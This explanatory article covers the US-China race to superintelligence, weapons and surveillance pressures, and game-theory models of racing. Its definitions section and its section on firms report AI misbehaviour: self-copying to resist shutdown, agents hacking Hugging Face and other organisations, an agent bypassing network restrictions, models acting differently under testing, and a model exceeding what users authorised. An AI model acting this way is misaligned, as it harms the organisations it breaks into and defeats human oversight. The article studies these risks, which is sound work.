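# The race to superintelligence and the pressure towards weapons races and surveillance

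## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The race to superintelligence is a competition among states and firms to build artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. The main competitors are a few American and Chinese companies and the two countries' governments. As of late 2026, no one has shown that such a system exists, but people in both countries already cite the prospect of one in arguments about national security.

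Some critics of the race to superintelligence argue that the fear of coming second will push governments into weapons races and mass surveillance, and that both will be hard to undo. They also argue that a slower path, built on AI systems with narrow purposes, would ease the pressure. The terms of this claim need defining because writers use several of them loosely and the US government recently gave one of them a new meaning.

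### From narrow AI to superintelligence

A narrow AI is a system built for one task or domain, such as software that looks for tumours in medical scans. It may outperform every human at its own job and be useless at anything else. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that most scholarship on AI and war concerns narrow AI.

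Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A single AGI could draft a contract, repair a payroll program and plan a chemistry experiment, each about as well as a competent professional. Experts disagree about when it will arrive. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Predicted dates have quickly moved earlier since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it is already here. Some of this disagreement is probably about what AGI means, since "most cognitive tasks" and "capable humans" are both vague.

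Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should handle the technology, describes it as a way to speed up all later military innovation. A superintelligence might, for example, design a missile defence that national laboratories have failed for decades to produce.

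In the United States, "superintelligence" now has a second, much weaker meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The Hindustan Times printed the text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order defines the new term the way existing US law defines artificial intelligence, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes this definition, which seems broad enough to include a spam filter.

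At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026, Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He was using his government's new name for AI in general. Researchers who write about the race still use the word in its older, stricter sense.

### The intelligence explosion and loss of control

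An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Each system helps engineers build a better one, which helps more with the next. Suppose people need twelve months to build the next generation of a system, this generation helps them finish its successor in six, and the time halves again at each step. Four generations then take twenty-two and a half months instead of four years. Similar loops could arise in AI chip design and manufacturing. Writers also call the software version recursive self-improvement.

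Nobody knows whether research would behave this way. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, the intervals might stop shrinking. Sceptics also point out that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army. But Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already, because AI engineering now relies so much on AI coding agents (programs that write and test software with little supervision). MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that can accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

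An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead in the race into a large one. A country a few months behind has time to adapt if superintelligence develops slowly, but if AGI leads to superintelligence within months, its rival may become vastly more powerful before the country can respond. Chinese writers discuss this possibility too. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion.

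That warning concerns loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose aims differ from theirs. The worry starts with reinforcement learning, a central training method in which developers reward a system for behaving as they want. They learn little from this about why the system behaved that way, because many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Some of those goals could produce very different behaviour once people use the system elsewhere. And since more resources and continued operation would help with almost any goal, a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction.

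For example, a system might copy itself to computers around the world before its engineers try to switch it off. It could harm people without being conscious or hating anyone, simply because its project consumed resources they depend on.

Current systems offer partial evidence at best. Rendall and colleagues see signs that AI systems already knowingly break rules that developers set to constrain them. They cite investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Breaking a rule to get a reward still falls short of escaping human correction altogether. In a 2023 review that Rendall and colleagues quote, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large risk to humanity's survival or that they pose none.

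### What AI could do in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread along the number line, and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which develop Lean and use it to formalise mathematics, certified within about a day that both the statement and the proof were correct.

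Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a similar problem in 1969. The method's calculus technique fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credited Claude with the crucial steps and admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts it had handled. He released no version that a person could read, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is strong evidence of ability in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but weaker evidence of ability in diplomacy or military planning, where no comparable check exists.

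School mathematics gives a rough sense of how fast AI is improving. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model began to excel at the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for teenagers. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with two others and is now Meta's chief AI officer, drew the comparison with o3 after Alpöge's announcement. According to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, Wang argued that AI has nearly solved coding, and that the remaining obstacles to outperforming the best humans in every field are practical ones such as specialist knowledge and experiments. His view of the remaining obstacles is a forecast by an executive at one of the competing companies.

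Tests of these systems have become harder to interpret because the most advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model on this point.

### The competitors

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu, which wants its next model to be "fully self-training". These companies compete with firms in both countries, so commercial rivalry and rivalry between states overlap. Zilan Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, by a matter of months on general benchmarks.

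The two governments influence the competition mainly by setting conditions for these companies. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, although it has repeatedly loosened the restrictions. Trump opposes any global regulation that would slow the technology, while Xi Jinping, China's president, calls for open-source AI and international cooperation. The two leaders have begun to discuss what Trump calls "joint guardrails". Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between the two powers.

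### The argument in five premises

Critics of the race put the argument in different ways and with different emphases. It can be broken into five premises.

1. States and firms are racing to superintelligence. "Race" has a specific sense here: each side speeds up, and accepts more risk, because it expects its rival to arrive first. Heavy spending alone would not qualify, since a company may invest simply because customers are willing to pay. The fear of arriving second makes most sense if superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the hope of military dominance is already "stoking a bitter race to maximize AI capabilities". Whether such a race serves the racers is a question for formal models and strategic analysis, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026)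 argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium instead.

2. The race drives them to build and automate weapons. AI could help a state invent new weapons, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a rival's critical infrastructure or sensors that reveal the position of its nuclear submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues list both. Automation means handing military decisions to machines, which becomes tempting when an enemy's machines act faster than people can think. Rendall and colleagues fear that this could extend to decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Behind both lies the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another less safe and provoke a response.

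3. The race drives them to watch rivals, their own industry and their citizens. Surveillance is the systematic watching of people, their messages or their movements by a state or firm. A government would watch rivals to learn how close they are to a breakthrough. It would watch its own industry to stop chips and trained models from leaking abroad, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend monitoring chip shipments and guarding against disloyal insiders. Citizens come into the argument because the same technology makes it cheap to watch a whole population, and a government that feels under threat may want to do so. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in Keep The Future Human, includes mass surveillance in a list of the harms that advanced AI could bring.

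4. These changes would be hard to reverse. The relevant notion is lock-in, a state of affairs that stays in place for a very long time because those who would change it cannot. A government that could detect every attempt to organise against it might never face an opposition large enough to remove it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of an "unshakable totalitarian regime" on this basis. With weapons the difficulty is different, since each state may refuse to give up a system while its rivals keep theirs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that rapid progress would force many hard-to-reverse decisions on governments in quick succession.

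5. A slower transition centred on narrow AI would weaken the pressure. This premise changes both the speed of development and the kind of system that developers build. Hospitals would still get better software for reading scans, but companies would hold off on systems that could outthink people in every field. A better scan reader gives no state power over its rivals, so governments would have less to fear from coming second. Proposals to slow down range from limits on particular systems to a worldwide moratorium, and even Wang has urged the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.

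A reader can accept some of these premises and reject others. For instance, rivalry might produce new weapons without causing democracies to spy on their own citizens, or it might produce both in a form that a later government could dismantle. Anyone arguing for a slower path also has to show that the race does harm, that slowing down is possible, and that it would reduce the harm.

The main rival view is that the danger lies in losing the race, because an authoritarian state that reached superintelligence first could gain a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues this in *The free world must prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). On this view, democracies should stay ahead and use their lead to make the technology safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also takes this position in an essay that Qian quotes.

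## Whether states and firms are racing to superintelligence

The argument against the race to superintelligence depends first on whether there is a race. American and Chinese companies are spending heavily on AI, but they are racing only if they hurry and accept more risk because they fear a rival will build superintelligence first. That motive is the hardest part to establish.

### What counts as a race

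Ordinary commercial rivalry can look like a race to superintelligence. A company that rushes out a coding assistant to keep its customers from switching to a competitor is doing what phone makers do every year, and it would do the same if everyone knew that superintelligence was impossible. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the company would do if its rivals slowed down. A company driven by fear of coming second could slow down too without falling behind, but one that mainly wants sales might see a chance to win more customers.

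Countries can also compete to spread AI through their economies. No single moment decides who wins this competition, since a country that puts good software into its hospitals a year late still gets most of the benefit. China's AI Plus plan, which promotes the use of AI across industries, belongs mostly to this kind of competition.

Politicians often use "race" for all of these at once. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) describes how people who promote the idea of a race combine research breakthroughs, control of technical standards and being first to AGI or superintelligence into a single contest between the United States and China. A speech about winning the AI race could therefore be about any of them.

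The US government's decision to rename AI "super intelligence" has made such speeches even harder to interpret. In September 2026 President Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a slogan that Rendall and colleagues quote. On 20 November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Because he only replaced "AI" with the new term, the later version is poor evidence that he had begun aiming for superintelligence in the strict sense.

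### The firms

The most useful evidence about firms is what they do when safety and speed conflict. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have in place as its models become more capable. Anthropic had pledged in the policy to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but removed the pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

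This is nearly a textbook case of racing. Anthropic's willingness to stop now depends on how close its competitors are, so it would accept a risk in a tight contest that it might refuse with a comfortable lead. A defender of the change may well be right that pausing alone would only put less careful companies in front, but participants in a race reason the same way.

Events the following summer are partial evidence against a race. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause covered the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this type until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during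 badly configured tests, the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

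OpenAI gave up a major release while its rivals were so close, which shows that competitive pressure still leaves firms some choice. But these pauses were responses to things that had already gone wrong, whereas Anthropic's old pledge would have required it to stop before anything did. The companies also decided what to pause and for how long, and two weeks is not much time to lose. The shelved release is better evidence of restraint because it probably cost OpenAI sales. However, OpenAI's agents had just hacked another business, and the company had lawsuits, investigators and nervous customers to consider, so caution may also have been in its commercial interest.

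Competition seems to set the normal pace of AI development, and firms slow down when a danger becomes concrete enough to embarrass them. This is weaker than the claim that nobody can stop, but it is still worrying if humanity might not recover from the first serious loss of control.

Some executives want to slow down together with some rivals while staying ahead of others. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that AI's abilities were advancing faster than its safeguards. He proposed that companies coordinate with each other and that the United States coordinate with other democracies, as Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports. He has also called for measures that would slow China's progress and widen the American lead, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. These positions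 are consistent if a larger lead over China gives American companies time to be careful, but to Beijing the plan looks like an attempt to win the race.

### The United States

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The U.S. government has not adopted the idea in that form, and private companies still build the leading American models and sell them to the public.

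Beall (2025) told Congress in June 2025 that there was "a race toward artificial superintelligence", which he described as humanity racing against time and its own creation. He warned that a superintelligence without guardrails could destroy electrical grids or develop incurable viruses.

The Trump administration has mostly used the word "race" in the ordinary competitive sense. In July 2025 it published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, and Trump said at an event with nearly the same name that America was "going to win it". The administration promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to victory, and Rendall and colleagues note that it cites the risk of losing ground when it argues against regulating AI. This argument matters more than the slogans because a government that drops a safety rule because its rival might overtake it is accepting risk for the sake of speed,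 as the definition of a race requires. But if it would have dropped the rule anyway because it dislikes regulation, the rival is only an excuse. The administration's general hostility to regulation makes it hard to know which is true in its case.

It took the same position in the autumn of 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". In November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that the country was ahead in "the SI race" and "must stay ahead". He argued that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. Trump was a little more flexible after meeting Xi Jinping. According to Frudd, he told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars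 of value". That objection is economic and would apply even if China had no AI industry.

The government's decisions on chips fit a race less well. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200, an advanced AI chip, to China under licence. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to the previous president, called the decision "nuts". A Brookings analysis defended it, arguing that AI progress had levelled off and that the critics' case depended on superintelligence being imminent. The claim about progress now looks out of date, given how much AI engineering has come to rely on AI coding agents, but the analysis was right about what the critics' case depended on. The decision suggests that the government either doesn't expect superintelligence soon or doesn't think it would decide who rules the world, since a government that believed both would be very unlikely to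 sell its rival the hardware to build it.

Rendall and colleagues also take the chip sales as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced. Bessent said in November that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but its policy has continued to include licensed H200 sales. Most likely, the administration wants American companies to lead a very valuable industry and has not settled on superintelligence as a goal.

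### China

The main argument that China is not racing to superintelligence is that its government has not acted as though it were. Rendall and colleagues see none of the secrecy and tight technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and find that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as though it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The most dangerous fiction* (2026), which concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

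Some of those actors profit from the story. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and Rendall and colleagues compare it with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", both of which would benefit his company. An executive who wants fewer rules and cheaper electricity is not a neutral source on Chinese intentions, but the story could still be true, and many people who repeat it presumably believe it.

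In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls it "complete BS" that the United States must move as fast as possible because China will not slow down.

An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations describes China as pursuing a somewhat different strategy, "by choice or by necessity". Many Chinese technologists and officials argue that the large language models favoured in Silicon Valley are not the best strategic route, an argument the analysis calls self-serving. If China concentrates on practical applications because it prefers them, it will probably continue to do so, but if it does so because it lacks advanced chips, it might start racing as soon as it has enough.

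Most of the evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. In September 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology firms, presented a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* describes the announcement as a shift in China's approach. The announcement also sent Alibaba's shares to historic levels, so the company had a reason to talk about superintelligence whether or not it had a plan to build it.

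Talk of AI that improves itself became common in 2026. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that by June Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), has since called self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI, while warning that it creates new risks for human oversight. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

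CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a report that researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies released in September. The report divides AI systems into five levels. People control most of the development at the lowest level, while a system at the highest level finds and corrects its own weaknesses and improves the way it improves itself.

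The experiments behind this are still modest. In one, a system called A-Evolve-Training made four rounds of changes to a medium-sized language model and slightly raised its test scores. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that programs have improved themselves through feedback for decades and that autonomous research is far harder. Kayla Blomqvist of Oxford thought the report offered no practical roadmap. UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* reports both reactions, and also that the researchers see self-improvement partly as an answer to the rising cost of building models. That obviously appeals to companies short of chips, and would do so with or without a race.

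The LessWrong author jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. That seems a fair summary of their public statements. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a company that builds a self-improving AGI might get superintelligence without planning to.

Chinese officials have been discussing loss of control for longer than many Americans realise. An AI safety framework released in September 2024 under the guidance of China's internet regulator did not rule out future systems copying themselves and seeking power. The September 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. NDTV's *Explained* traces this history up to July 2026, when Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

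In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party journal *Qiushi* warned that AI might threaten human survival after an intelligence explosion. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers take the warning as the journal's own view and see no change in policy. The article did not call for slowing down AI development.

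A government that believes in an intelligence explosion might hold back because the explosion is dangerous, or hurry because it does not want the Americans to control one. A September article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, suggests that Beijing feels some of the worry about American control. Chen was mainly concerned with threats to the Party's political control, such as faked videos of senior officials, but he also warned that countries with an advantage in AI might impose technology controls and monopolise industry standards.

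It is also hard to know how much weight to give China's calls for caution. A country that is behind gains from rules that restrain the leader, so China would have reason to call for caution even if it did not mean it. A secret programme could also be missing from the public evidence, although a large one would need chips and data centres that are hard to hide. From what is known, China is competing hard in AI and some of its companies are working on AI that improves itself, but there is little sign that the state has organised this effort around reaching superintelligence first.

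### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and Chinese governments talked about AI throughout 2026. They had held no official dialogue on the subject since May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026), but when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start one. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

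At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi added a channel for communicating about AI incidents to the dialogue. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which describes the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" as a place to exchange views on risks and benefits and schedules the next exchange for no later than November. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's statement called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

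Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans to take part in every military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported more vaguely that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

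Neither meeting limited how fast either country may develop AI or how capable its systems may become. When CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could cooperate with China and still win, he answered that the two issues were "very different". Rivals can indeed agree on rules for using a technology while competing to build it. The talks are evidence that both governments see shared dangers, but only weak evidence that either is restraining its AI development.

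### The missile gap

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that Americans are mistaken about China's aims, there may still be reason to worry, since the United States has sped up an arms programme because of a false belief before.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket it had designed as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 operational ICBMs in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Politicians and journalists called the expected American shortfall the missile gap. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

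The gap turned out to be in America's favour. As late as June 1961, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 50 and 100 ICBM launchers. Photographs from the first spy satellites led them to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 that September. Historians now usually say the Soviet Union had deployed about four ICBMs, while the United States had several dozen.

The American build-up continued even after Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The Soviet Union was actually the one behind, and in 1962 Khrushchev tried to partly close the gap by placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war. After he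 had to withdraw them, the Soviet Union expanded its force to more than 1,500 ICBMs by the early 1970s.

This rivalry had other causes besides the false belief. Both countries were already building missiles, and the US Air Force wanted more of them whatever the Soviet Union had. The belief probably made the build-up faster and larger, and gave supporters of the build-up an argument that was hard to oppose in public. By the time satellites had disproved it, the United States had committed budgets and factories, and the Soviet Union had good reason to respond to the missiles it could see.

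Rendall and colleagues fear a similar sequence with AI. They argue that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the American story takes hold. So far, there is more evidence that Americans believe the story than that China is responding to it. China's foreign ministry has complained that "threat narratives" make cooperation on AI regulation harder, and Chen has named American models as threats to Chinese infrastructure, but neither statement amounts to a crash programme.

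A mistake about AI could take longer to correct than a mistake about missiles. Satellites could photograph launch sites, but we have no comparable way to measure an AI system's abilities, and Rendall and colleagues describe existing assessments as imprecise and often wrong. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so American researchers can test them directly. But those tests cannot rule out that a company has kept a better model private, and an anxious government is likely to worry that one has.

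A mistaken belief that another country is racing is therefore enough to make a country speed up. If the other country sees this and concludes that it must speed up too, the two are then actually racing.

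## When rivals gain by racing and when they gain by holding back

A country that believes its rival is racing has a reason to speed up, but it also has a reason to fear the outcome. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, can help show which reason should outweigh the other if the country pursues its own interests. Some researchers who have applied it to AI conclude that rational countries would race even if they expected to destroy themselves, while others think the same countries would agree to stop.

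### Two kinds of dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would rather hold back together than race each other. In the table below, two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. The first number in each cell is what Country 1 gets, the second is what Country 2 gets, and higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
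|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 6 by holding back too and 7 by racing. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. Country 1 therefore races in either case. Country 2 reasons the same way, and they end up with 5 each when they could have had 6. Promising to hold back would not help, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

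Now suppose that racing is more dangerous, so that both countries lose another 2 points whenever anyone races.

| Trust dilemma | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Country 1 races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Country 1 no longer gains by racing against a country that holds back, since it would get 5 instead of 6. But it still does better by racing if Country 2 races. This is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only from fear that the other will race. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. With these numbers, Country 1 should hold back if it thinks there is at least a two in three chance that Country 2 will.

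Governments facing a trust dilemma mainly need to convince each other that they are holding back, and inspections might be enough for that. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government would still want to race even if a perfect inspection showed that the other was holding back, so someone would also have to change the payoffs, for example by punishing whoever races.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

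Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early and influential model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team in the model has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that this AI does not cause a disaster. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

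Enmity determines how much the losers gain from someone else's safe victory. If there is no enmity, they are as happy as if they had won. If enmity is total, they get nothing, and a team that is behind has no reason to take any safety precautions. To stay ahead, the leader must then keep its safety level no higher than its lead in skill. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to one half, the team behind would rather lose to a careful leader than win recklessly, so the leader can double its safety level to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent.

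Surprisingly, a race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's skill. Suppose two teams are total enemies, and their skills are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both skill levels are public, the leader's safety equals its lead, which is one third on average, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. A team that knows its rival is close behind will cut safety almost to nothing, while a team that does not know where it stands has reason to compromise, since cutting safety might be unnecessary or might not be enough to win.

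Knowledge can also help in this model, because a leader who knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win. But on average, knowledge raises the risk in close races more than it lowers it in lopsided ones. More competitors also raise the risk. When teams know nothing about anyone's skill, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 67 percent with three.

These percentages are not forecasts. They partly reflect the model's assumption that disaster is no worse for a team than losing to a total enemy, and that assumption seems wrong for superintelligence. A government that thinks human extinction is much worse than defeat would choose more safety than the model predicts.

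### How large the danger has to be

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, model a race in which exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects safety. If either accelerates, both face the risk of a catastrophe, and the model sets no limit on how harmful that catastrophe could be.

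Let x be the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first against one that accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (prize for coming first − prize for coming second) > cost of catastrophic risk.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by being the only one to accelerate. For example, suppose the prizes for first and second are worth 10 and 2, and a country at the baseline pace has a 25 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.25 × 8, or 2. A cost of 1 gives the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table above, and a cost of 3 gives those in the trust dilemma table. So the same rivalry can be either kind of game, depending on how dangerous racing is and how much better it is to come first.

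Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries share one assessment of the risks and rewards, but acknowledge that real governments may not. If one government puts the cost at 1 and the other at 3, the less worried government will race whatever the other does, and the more worried one will then race as well. Persuading only one government that AGI is dangerous would therefore achieve little.

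Countries can change their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a repeated game in which AGI may arrive in any round. The two countries could agree that if either accelerates, both will keep accelerating from then on. This threat can keep both from racing if they care enough about the future and can detect cheating. It fails in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma if both know which round will be the last. Neither can be punished later for racing in that round, so both will race in it. Because they will race in the last round regardless, the threat can't deter them in the round before it either, and so on back to the first.

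Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems far away. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country gains 1 by racing alone. Suppose each country picks one pace and keeps it until AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI is 10 percent in each round, the careful pace has to earn about 0.11 more per round in the meantime than racing alone would, to offset that gain. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 1 more per round. Even the smaller requirement may be hard to meet, since companies often make more money by releasing products sooner.

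Another RAND researcher is less optimistic about repeated play. In the basic game in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. In Root's analysis, repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do new "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Root finds that cooperation might become possible if the game includes existential risks that accumulate over time, which agrees with the RAND model's finding that a large enough shared danger can change the game.

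### The case for a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions made by people who want to race to superintelligence, and argues that together they make racing extremely dangerous. The first is that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

If a country were about to gain a military advantage from superintelligence, a rival might attack to prevent it. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be just as dangerous to the country that built it if it escaped control. To give a lasting lead, the system would have to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, and systems are hardest to control when they are improving rapidly. Whoever commanded such a system could also overpower the institutions of their own country, so winning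 the race might end democracy in the United States.

Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think each state would prefer not to build superintelligence if it were confident that the other would not. They illustrate this with a game in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. In the trust dilemma table above, the figure was two in three. States need less trust to hold back when a race would be much worse than mutual restraint, which is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

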